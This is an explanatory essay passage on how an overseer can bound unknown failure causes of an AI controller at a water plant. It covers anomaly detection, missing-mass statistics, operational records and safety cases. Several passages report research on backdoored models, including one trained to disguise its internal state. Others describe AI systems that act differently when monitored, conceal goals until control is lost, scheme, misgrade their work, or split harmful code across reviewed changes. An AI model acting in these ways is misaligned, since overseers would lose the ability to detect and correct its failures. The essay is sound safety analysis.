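Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this and many other detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when some names appeared in the question and to use a faulty shortcut when others did. They trained the detectors only on easy questions that the models had answered normally, then tested whether the detectors could identify the shortcut on harder ones. They scored each detector by AUROC,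 the chance that it ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

On Llama, the detectors' average score was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each kind of arithmetic question, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for each of the five other subjects. Llama had not properly learned the shortcut in three of those subjects, so there was little to detect. The detectors also did badly in the two subjects where it had learned the shortcut. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

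On Mistral, the detector based on d scored 0.83 when the normal method and the shortcut gave the same answer, and 0.79 when they gave different answers. This supports the basic idea, because the detector often detected an unusual process even when the output was correct.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a different method. They make many small changes to a model's internal settings and record how each change affects its loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a given output. If two cases depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together. The table gives invented figures for the water plant's AI.

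| Small change to the AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with trusted night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a trusted night | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Loss on an ordinary new night | +4 | −2 | +2 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss on a suspicious night | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a particular trigger. On language models, it scored between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, it scored 1.00 even though the researchers had trained the model to disguise its internal state, while the best older detector they compared it with scored 0.91. It did less well on image models when only one in a thousand training examples contained the trigger, though it still beat the alternatives.

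Backdoors are probably easier to detect than the valve rhythm, because a backdoored model does something distinctly different when it sees the trigger. The method can catch the rhythm only if the AI processes the dangerous nights differently from the trusted ones. If the AI doesn't know about the rhythm, it may process both the same way. If it does know and checks for the rhythm every night, the check also happens on trusted nights and may look normal.

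The engineers also need a set of nights on which they trust how the AI reached its answer, which Keenan and colleagues list as a limitation. Clean water samples can show that the AI was right to call the water safe, but not that it had the right reasons. The requirement isn't absolute, since detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the same trigger. A more basic difficulty, raised in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that researchers still need better ways to tell where one mechanism in a network ends and another begins.

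If the engineers set the detector to flag 5% of ordinary nights, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the rhythm occurs once in 500 years, that is roughly 9,000 false alarms for every real failure. That many would be acceptable if the engineers responded to each flag by keeping the water in the tank and running an extra test, but far too many if they had to investigate what the AI was doing each time.

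## Can the probability of unlisted failures be bounded?

To check the plant against its licence limit of 0.0020 a year, the overseer needs an upper bound on the probability of unlisted failures, which a detector that flags unusual nights doesn't provide. Statistical methods can provide one without identifying any causes, but the bound is often too high to be useful, and it depends on assumptions that may not hold in a plant run by an AI.

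Capture–recapture estimates the number of unlisted causes, but the overseer may instead want to bound their total probability. No record of incidents can put an upper bound on the number, because if the plant had a million extra causes with a combined probability of one in a billion, the record would almost certainly look the same. The total probability is easier to bound. If a million rare causes together produced a large share of incidents, many incidents in the record would have a cause that appears only once.

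### Counting the causes that appear once

Suppose the water plant and others like it have recorded 200 minor incidents, such as pump stoppages and low-chlorine alarms, and engineers have identified the cause of each. Most of the causes appear several times, but 12 appear exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the causes that are not in the record, which is also the chance that the next incident will have a new cause. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of causes that appear once, divided by the number of incidents:

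12 / 200 = 6%

This works because each incident in the record can be treated as the next one, with the other 199 as the record so far. For 12 of the 200 incidents, the cause doesn't appear among the other 199, so the "next" incident has a new cause 6% of the time.

The algebra is short. If a cause has probability *p* of producing any given incident, it is absent from all *n* incidents with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore

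E[missing mass] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

where the sum is over all causes. The same cause appears exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of the estimate:

E[estimate] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p* in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare cause. McAllester and Schapire prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n* on average, or half a percentage point here.

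The method came from wartime codebreaking. The German navy's Enigma keys used three-letter sequences that operators picked from a book, and operators tended to pick the same ones, such as an entry at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had come up before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

The 6% applies to minor incidents, and the share for the top event could be very different. In the running example, the unlisted cause accounts for 67% of the probability that untreated water reaches the mains. Both figures could be correct, because the causes that stop pumps differ from those that let untreated water through while the pumps are working.

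The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the incidents. If they split pump failures into many types, the estimate rises because more causes appear only once. If they attribute the valve-rhythm incident to a faulty sensor, it falls because they count a new cause as a repeat.

### How far off the 6% could be

McAllester and Schapire's main result is a guaranteed upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the probabilities of the individual causes,

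missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 200 incidents and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.56 × 0.143, or about 65 percentage points. The overseer can then be 95% confident that the missing mass is below 71%, which is not much help. The other bound, which limits the error in both directions, has a margin of about 400 percentage points at this sample size, so it rules out nothing. The overseer would need about 24,000 incidents to reduce the 65-point margin to 6 points.

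*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a later, tighter bound: the chance that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than ε is at most e^(−ε²n). Combining this with McAllester and Schapire's bound on how far the estimate differs from its own average lowers the limit from 71% to about 39%.

These limits have to hold for the least favourable set of causes imaginable, so the error is usually much smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give an approximation for large samples:

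mean squared error ≈ (1/n) × [2D/n + (S/n)(1 − S/n)]

Here *S* is the expected number of causes that appear once, and *D* is the expected number that appear twice. If the record has 12 causes that appear once and 10 that appear twice, the typical error is about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.5% to 11.5%. By the same kind of approximation, the typical error at this sample size is at most about 5.6 points, and no other method has a worst case below about 3.5 points.

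A better estimator therefore can't help much. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for improved estimators, and the ones it found had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error. This would reduce a typical error of 2.8 points to about 2.5.

The overseer could also ask how probable any single unrecorded cause might be. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the example of a New Zealand report on 75 types of cancer. In one year, Maori women and girls under 30 had 58 new cases of 37 types, but the other 38 types could still occur in that group. He derives an upper limit on the probability of the most likely unseen type. The limit doesn't depend on how many types there are, and for 200 incidents it is about 3.2%.

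| What the overseer wants to know | What 200 incidents show |
|---|---|
| Best estimate of the missing mass | 6% |
| Rough 95% range, if ten causes appear twice | 0.5% to 11.5% |
| Guaranteed 95% limit on the missing mass | 71%, or about 39% with the later bound |
| 95% limit on the likeliest single unrecorded cause | 3.2% |
| Number of unrecorded causes | No upper limit |

Because the number of unrecorded causes has no upper limit, the overseer can't multiply it by 3.2% to get a limit on their total.

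### Why no estimator works for every distribution

An estimate of the missing mass can have a small additive error but a large relative error. If the true missing mass is 0.5% and the estimate is 1%, the estimate is off by only half a percentage point but is twice the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can be relied on to get the relative error below any chosen level, even with unlimited data, without assumptions about how probability is spread over the causes.

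The proof uses pairs of rare causes. Suppose two causes together produce 0.4% of incidents, and one is three times as common as the other. All the rarer causes together produce another 0.4%. The record contains one member of the pair and none of the rarer causes. If it contains the less common member, the missing mass is 0.3% + 0.4% = 0.7%. If it contains the more common one, the missing mass is 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5%. The record can look the same in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer, although the true value is 1.4 times as large in the first case as in the second.

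With a longer record, we could tell which member of the pair is more common. But by then the missing mass would consist of still rarer causes, and the next pair could create the same ambiguity. Mossel and Ohannessian construct a set of causes in which this keeps happening as the record grows.

Additive bounds are still possible because the probabilities get smaller with each pair. An estimate of 0.6% would be off by 0.1 percentage points in either case above, and the error for the next pair would be smaller, even though the ratio stays at 1.4. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) reviews additive bounds that hold for any distribution. Such a bound may be enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether the missing mass is above 20%, but it is useless for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2%, which is the kind of precision rare disasters usually require.

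The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but doesn't show that Good–Turing estimates are usually bad. The proof shows only that a relative error of about one part in 10,000 occurs with a probability of about one in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try hard to improve those numbers.

Some assumptions about the rare causes make accurate estimates possible again. Good–Turing works if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare causes are numerous enough to keep turning up. An example is a power law in which the tenth most common cause is 1/100 as probable as the most common, and the hundredth is 1/10,000 as probable. More generally, it works if the expected number of causes that appear exactly once grows without limit as the record gets longer. That number stays bounded when each cause is half as probable as the one before.

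Even then, an analyst who knows that each cause's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous one's can estimate that fraction from the common causes and extrapolate to the rest. This doesn't work for the pairs in the proof, because their order varies without a pattern.

In *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) found a simpler proof of the theorem and worked out how quickly the estimates improve under a power law. In the example above, the relative error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many incidents. They also showed that no estimator can improve faster for every power law of this kind.

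The overseer still has to decide whether any of these assumptions fits the water plant. Two hundred incidents show how the common causes are distributed, but the assumptions are about rare causes, most of which aren't in the record. An overseer who assumes a heavy tail because the mathematics requires it is guessing about causes nobody has seen.

### Why Good–Turing doesn't work on an AI's list

Good–Turing needs incidents that occur independently, with each cause appearing as often as it really happens. The incident records can't be replaced with the AI's list, because the AI deliberately wrote each of its four causes once. Applying the method to that list would give an estimated missing mass of 4/4 = 100%, which is meaningless.

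Asking the AI repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the overseer asks for four causes in each of 50 fresh sessions and gets 200 entries, with 12 causes that appear only once. The estimate is again 6%, but it is now the chance that the AI's next entry will be one it hasn't given before. Even this is approximate, since the AI avoids repeating itself within a list. If the AI never lists the valve rhythm, that cause adds nothing to the 6%.

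The overseer can use the calculation to tell when asking the same AI again is unlikely to produce anything new, but cannot use it to estimate how often the plant fails for reasons the AI never mentions.

### Bounding the outcome instead of the causes

The overseer can avoid the problem of sorting causes by counting only top events. Suppose that comparable plants have run for a total of 300 plant-years and untreated water has never reached the mains. If the yearly probability from all causes together is *f*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

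(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / 300 ≈ 3 / 300 = 0.01

This is known as the rule of three. The upper bound it gives is ten times the sum of the four named branches and five times the licence limit. If the figures for those branches are right, unlisted causes could still contribute up to about 0.009 a year.

| Plant-years without a top event | 95% upper limit on the yearly probability | Chance of this record if the true total is 0.0030 |
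|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 97% |
| 300 | 0.010 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 5% |
| 1,500 | 0.0020 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.01% |

The overseer would need 1,500 plant-years without a top event to show that the plants meet the licence limit. If the true total is 0.0030, a top event would almost certainly occur before then. The test would therefore probably reveal the problem, but only after a town had drunk untreated water.

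Like the holding tank, this limit works whatever the cause, including causes that nobody has a concept for, as long as the engineers notice the event.

Some top events may go unnoticed. If the laboratory detects only half of them, 300 plant-years with no detected events count as only 150, and the limit rises to 0.02. If nobody tests for a contaminant, the record will stay clean however often the water contains it, and the rule of three gives no limit on the probability of this failure.

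### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a plant before it starts running, but the rule of three doesn't use that knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use it, but requires a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief from the overseer, such as "I am 80% confident that the yearly probability is at most 0.0010." The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and reports the most pessimistic result, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains in a study of self-driving cars.

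For the water plant, the most pessimistic prior is easy to find. It puts the 80% exactly at 0.0010, because any lower figure would make a quiet record more likely and so strengthen the overseer's belief. It puts the other 20% just above the licence limit of 0.0020, because a higher figure would fit a quiet record less well. After *T* quiet plant-years, the overseer's confidence that the plant meets its limit is then at least

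θ(1 − a)ᵀ / [θ(1 − a)ᵀ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ᵀ]

where θ is the starting confidence, *a* is 0.0010 and *b* is 0.0020.

| Quiet plant-years | Starting confidence 50% | Starting confidence 80% | Starting confidence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 300 | 57% | 84% | 92% |
| 1,500 | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Three hundred quiet plant-years barely change the answer, so it depends almost entirely on the starting belief of 80%. The overseer therefore shouldn't base that belief on the AI's list, whose total of 0.0010 is right only if the list is complete. It needs another basis, such as how similar plants performed after their engineers had made similar calculations.

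Using a prior concentrated on two points prevents the analyst from gaining confidence through an arbitrary choice of curve, although no one actually holds such a belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that any particular mathematical form for the prior is questionable when a system has few or no recorded failures. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the overseer adds more detail to the stated belief.

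The method also allows for some uncertainty about what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative limits on the total probability of failure for software that can fail through false positives or false negatives, even when the assessor doesn't know which type each recorded failure was. These limits are useful to an overseer who can count failures but can't classify them, though someone still has to recognise each one as a failure.

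### Four assumptions that can break

**Independence.** The 300 plant-years might come from 30 plants that each ran for ten years. If the dangerous conditions arise in a regional heatwave that affects every plant at once, the overseer has closer to ten independent observations than 300, and the limit rises from 0.010 to 0.26. Plants that run copies of the same AI controller are especially likely to fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by taking the worst case over beliefs about both dependence and the failure rate.

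**Unchanged conditions.** If the developer replaced the controller after 200 of the 300 plant-years, only the last 100 are evidence about the new one, and the limit is 0.03. Thirty plants would need 50 years to reach 1,500 plant-years with one version of the software, and developers update AI systems far more often than that. Fixing recorded causes can also make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If engineers halve the combined rate of recorded causes, unrecorded causes are no more frequent than before, but the probability that one of them causes the next incident rises from 6% to about 11%.

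Estimating the probability of unlisted failures from past records assumes that no adversary is involved. Unlike a random fault, an attacker might wait until the inspectors leave, and an AI controller might behave differently when it detects monitoring. In either case, a clean record from monitored years is very weak evidence about unmonitored ones. An attacker can also choose the failure that has been rarest in the record because nobody has prepared for it. No fixed probability describes that choice, so the overseer can't estimate one by counting past failures.

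All of these limits apply to probability, but a rare cause can still account for most of the expected harm. The overseer can't fix this by extrapolating from the worst event so far. Mossel and Ohannessian prove a second theorem for quantities measured on a continuous scale, which would include the size of a contamination. Without assumptions about the distribution's tail, the chance that the next observation will exceed every previous one can't be learned to within a relative error either.

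### Estimating rare failures in language models

AI developers face a similar problem when they test language models for rare bad behaviour. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite a safety evaluation in which a model never misgraded its work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%, or 1,100 failures in a million uses. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review. They argue that a measured rate of zero does not show that the true rate is zero.

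The main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained further to write code that compares secret passwords safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time this takes can leak information about the password. Two thousand attempts usually produce no failures. Measuring the failure rate directly, both before and after the extra training, takes a few hundred thousand attempts.

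ALE makes the failure common enough to count, then works backwards. The extra training changed the probability of each possible next word, and the method reverses that change and exaggerates the reversal:

log p(α) = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] − constant

Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the model before the extra training. Larger values push the model further towards the old behaviour. In the password example, the method set α to 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The researchers use the word probabilities in those failures to work out how fast the failure rate changes with α. They then extrapolate back to the trained model, assuming that the logarithm of the rate keeps changing at the same speed.

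The tests compared the method's estimates with 41 failure rates that had also been measured directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three. That is impressive for about a thousand labelled attempts per batch, but all the tests used one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also requires a judge that can recognise the failure, so it can estimate how rare a specified failure is but can't find one that nobody has specified.

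Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting, which weights each failure in the amplified batch by how likely the trained model would have been to produce it. This worked well for failures that took only one form, but sometimes gave badly wrong results on longer programs, which could fail in several ways. Another 2026 paper combines reweighting with a different way of making failures common.

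In one case, none of the failing programs that the trained model wrote appeared among the failures in the amplified batch. Reweighting estimated the failure rate at 1.3% of its directly measured value. The 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of that value, so the estimate looked precise despite the large error. Extrapolation did much better here, at 1.3 times the measured rate, but in another case its estimate was about an eighth of the measured rate, and its interval did not include that rate.

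Reichherzer and colleagues warn that these intervals "cannot cover failure forms absent from a batch". The intervals come from resampling the failures the researchers collected, and resampling can't produce a kind of failure that isn't among them. The researchers could measure how many forms were absent only because they had separate direct measurements. Someone using the method to avoid direct measurement wouldn't have these.

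Engineers at the water plant would run the same risk if they sped up testing by overheating the pumps and feeding noise to the sensors. They might collect 100 failures in a month and calculate a narrow interval for the plant's failure rate. If the extra stress never produced the valve rhythm, that interval would leave out the cause of two thirds of the real risk.

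## How should an overseer decide when no useful bound exists?

The overseer of the water plant still has to approve or refuse the AI controller without a useful bound on the yearly probability of failure. The operating record only supports an upper bound of about 0.01, which is well above the licence limit of 0.0020.

Many industries use safety cases to make such decisions. In a safety case, developers lay out their reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, along with the evidence for each reason. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and some AI developers now include them in their safety policies (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

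### Where a safety case depends on completeness

A safety case for the water plant would start with the claim that untreated water reaches the mains less than once in 500 years. Engineers would support it with a smaller claim about each of the four branches, and back those with maintenance records and tests. But the four smaller claims don't imply the main one unless the engineers add a fifth claim that no other cause matters.

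*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this a completeness claim. The paper examines a draft safety case which argues that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Its checklist for developers recommends stating a completeness claim wherever a step in the argument assumes that nobody has missed a relevant case.

Once the claim is explicit, reviewers can look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. A connection between a private well and the mains would contradict the completeness claim. Out-of-date drawings would weaken the evidence for it. If the AI had learned to write whatever list its trainers would mark as complete, the engineers could infer little from how complete the list looked.

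The completeness claim can also limit confidence in the whole case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment whose seven parts all had to be true, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Suppose the engineers at the water plant are 99% sure of each of the four branches but only 50% sure that the list is complete. If these doubts are independent, the engineers can be only about 48% confident in the whole case (0.99⁴ × 0.5). Checking the pumps, valve, sensor and power supply perfectly would raise that only to 50%.

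The checklist also covers whether developers have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, and suggests a plan for monitoring them. Developers can't test an AI in advance for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so the draft case relies on monitoring after release. But Barrett, Fox and colleagues recognise that monitoring might miss a new kind of attack too. Their method requires someone to assess the risk from that remaining doubt, which means estimating the likelihood and severity of something unknown. They tentatively suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand a failure whatever its cause.

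### Accepting the risk that remains

Feakins and colleagues write that safety engineers usually try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the ones they can't eliminate, and document the risk that remains. A named risk owner then either accepts that risk or pays to reduce it further. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues apply this standard even to existential catastrophe, where even a tiny chance could otherwise seem to rule out deployment.

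This works well for a named branch. The manager of the water plant can compare the price of a third disinfectant pump with the benefit of reducing the 0.0004 probability of pump failure. The manager can't do this for the valve rhythm, which has no entry in the records and no known probability. Signing to accept "all other causes" therefore means much less than signing to accept the risk of pump failure.

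The paper's own example of a safety argument has this gap. Its main claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe, but the supporting argument covers only two dangers: an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals and an AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Feakins and colleagues offer these as illustrations, but a longer list would still need a claim that it is complete.

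Their criticism of existing AI safety cases is more helpful here. They object that developers tend to call a system safe because they found nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. Similarly, if engineers laid out the pipes so that no sequence of valve movements could carry raw water past the dosing point, they would depend less on a list of the dangerous sequences.

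### A register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers keep a register of what they don't understand. For each entry, they record how well they understand it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they have to close the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or not make the decision.

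They tried this on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. The company starts from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that the AI can't do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share) unless it has situational awareness. Google DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about AI models and how people deploy and oversee them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking new information about its current situation.

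The reviewers found no evidence in the case for its claim that this division was complete. In the register, the decision-maker is marked as "partially" understanding whether the three parts are necessary and sufficient, and the decision depends on that question. Under the method's rules, the company must then resolve the question, justify deferring to someone else, or make no decision.

Another entry concerns coding-agent failures that nobody can list. For these, the decision-maker relies on an argument that something will limit the severity of the harm, whatever the failure is. One such limit proposed in the case is a physical restriction on the robots that the agent's code can't override.

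The register can also partly record a concept gap. An engineer at the water plant can't write "the valve rhythm" in it, but can write "whether the four branches are complete", with the answers "partially" and "yes". The person who assessed the robotics argument recorded a similar suspicion: "The total completeness here makes me wary in and of itself".

During the trial, the team compared its case with guidance on dishonest employees and realised that it hadn't considered an AI that manipulates staff or one that lets an outsider into the company's systems. However, this was a 12-week exercise in which team members played the roles. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't take them, so the trial shows that people can fill in such a register but not that it improves their decisions.

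### What AI companies commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process intended to find new categories of risk.

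Cohere's policy leaves out some risks that other companies track, such as AI systems that copy themselves, on the grounds that research on how likely they are is still immature. That seems a poor reason to delete a branch, because a risk can be large even when the evidence about it is weak.

The scores measure public commitments, so a company may search harder than its policy suggests. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues didn't count it because they scored only the policies themselves. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's policy.

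### Four responses at the water plant

An overseer who can't bound the remaining risk can add a numerical margin, limit exposure and extend it in stages, prefer actions that can be undone, or decline. The table applies these options to the water plant, where each top event makes 100 people ill unless something limits the harm. It uses the true probabilities, which the overseer doesn't know.

| Response | Yearly probability of untreated water in the mains | People ill each time | Expected illnesses a year |
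|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plant as it is | 0.0030 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Add a margin, then a third pump to satisfy it | 0.0026 | 100 | 0.26 |
| Let the AI supply a tenth of the town | 0.0030 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Keep the ability to switch back within a day | 0.0030 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Decline | Depends on the human operators | Depends on the human operators | Depends on the human operators |

**Adding a margin.** With the margin ratio of 2 taken from past space programmes, the calculated total is 0.0030, and the overseer would correctly refuse the licence. But suppose the engineers add a third pump, which reduces the pump branch from 0.0004 to 0.000008 if the pumps fail independently. The named total falls to about 0.0006 and the calculated total, with the same ratio, falls to about 0.0018. The plant now appears to meet its limit, although the valve rhythm is as likely as before and the true total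 is 0.0026.

A ratio assumes that unlisted risk is proportional to known risk, so improving a pump also shrinks the allowance for causes that have nothing to do with pumps. A fixed allowance of 0.0020, reduced only when there is evidence about unlisted causes, would be safer. With that allowance, no improvement to the named branches could bring the plant within its limit, so the overseer would need another response.

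The overseer can limit exposure by letting the AI supply only a tenth of the town, so that a failure makes about 10 people ill instead of 100. This reduces the harm even from causes that nobody can describe. But a first stage without failures gives little evidence about whether to extend it, because the rhythm has only a 0.2% chance of appearing in one year and 2% in ten.

Extending in stages helps only if early failures are small, visible and reasonably frequent. If the rhythm let a trickle of raw water through every month, regular sampling would probably reveal it within the first year. The early stages also have to resemble the later ones, and they don't if the rhythm occurs only at full flow. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that when people can foresee only the next step, they need to be able to recover from a mistake and to have the resources to work out what to do afterwards.

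The overseer could also limit the AI's authority, so that it proposes valve movements and an operator approves them. Approval wouldn't stop the rhythm if each movement looks harmless by itself. In the robotics case, an agent could similarly spread harmful code over several changes that each pass review. The case therefore proposes analysing the agent's whole history of changes together, but acknowledges that this control has no standard precedent.

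**Preferring actions that can be undone.** The town could keep its old control system and trained operators so that it can switch back. If raw water would otherwise flow for four days, switching back within one day might reduce the number of people ill from 100 to 25. But the licence limits the number of events, so the plant would still break it unless the engineers caught the water before it reached the mains, for example in a holding tank.

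This response assumes that someone notices the failure in time and that switching back restores the earlier situation. Suspending the coding agent at the robotics company does nothing about code already running in robots the company has sold, and the register records doubt about whether a recall would work at scale. The company also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more controls and evidence. The water plant's overseer could similarly approve a year of simulator tests, which would be easy to stop and couldn't contaminate anything.

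Being able to undo mistakes doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reconstruct the argument, such an AI would conceal its goals until people had already lost control. If that is right, the early stages would go well and people would learn nothing from them. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that irreversible harms remove the feedback that allowed other industries to improve gradually.

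Refusing the AI controller avoids its unlisted failures but keeps the human operators' failures. Suppose operator mistakes of all kinds make an average of 0.5 people ill a year, and the AI's listed failures would account for 0.1. The AI then does less harm than the operators if its unlisted failures add fewer than 0.4 illnesses a year. If each unlisted failure would make 100 people ill, the yearly probability of one must be below 0.004. The overseer can then judge whether the probability is likely to be above 0.004, which is easier than estimating it.

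But if the unlisted cause could make 20,000 people ill, the figure falls to 0.00002, and no feasible test could show that the plant is below it. Declining is then reasonable unless something limits the severity. The overseer should still estimate the downsides of declining. In the robotics trial, the decision-maker understood the downsides of declining or delaying "not at all", even though the decision depended on them.

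### Demanding completeness and excusing its absence

If regulators demanded proof of completeness, they would have to forbid every new system and many old ones. Even forty years without incident at a plant with human operators give a 95% upper limit no lower than about 0.07 incidents a year. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that licensing authorities routinely approve critical systems that don't exist yet, using evidence from earlier systems, tests of components and established theory. This works when the new system is of a familiar kind, as the water plant's pumps are. A controller that relies on distinctions people lack is much less familiar.

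On the other hand, if regulators accept "unknown unknowns" as a routine line, developers have little reason to search, because they can acknowledge that some risks are unpredictable without having looked for any. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and the low scores for identifying unknown risks suggest that this worry applies to AI companies' policies too.

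Outside reviewers can make the search more serious. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an external review that found that a missile defence system was at risk of launching inadvertently. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

An overseer could accept the entry "all other causes" only if it comes with a record of who searched, what methods they used and what they found. The entry should also state what limits the harm if the search missed something, and what discovery would suspend the licence. At the water plant, that discovery might be one bad sample taken while the pumps were adding the required dose.
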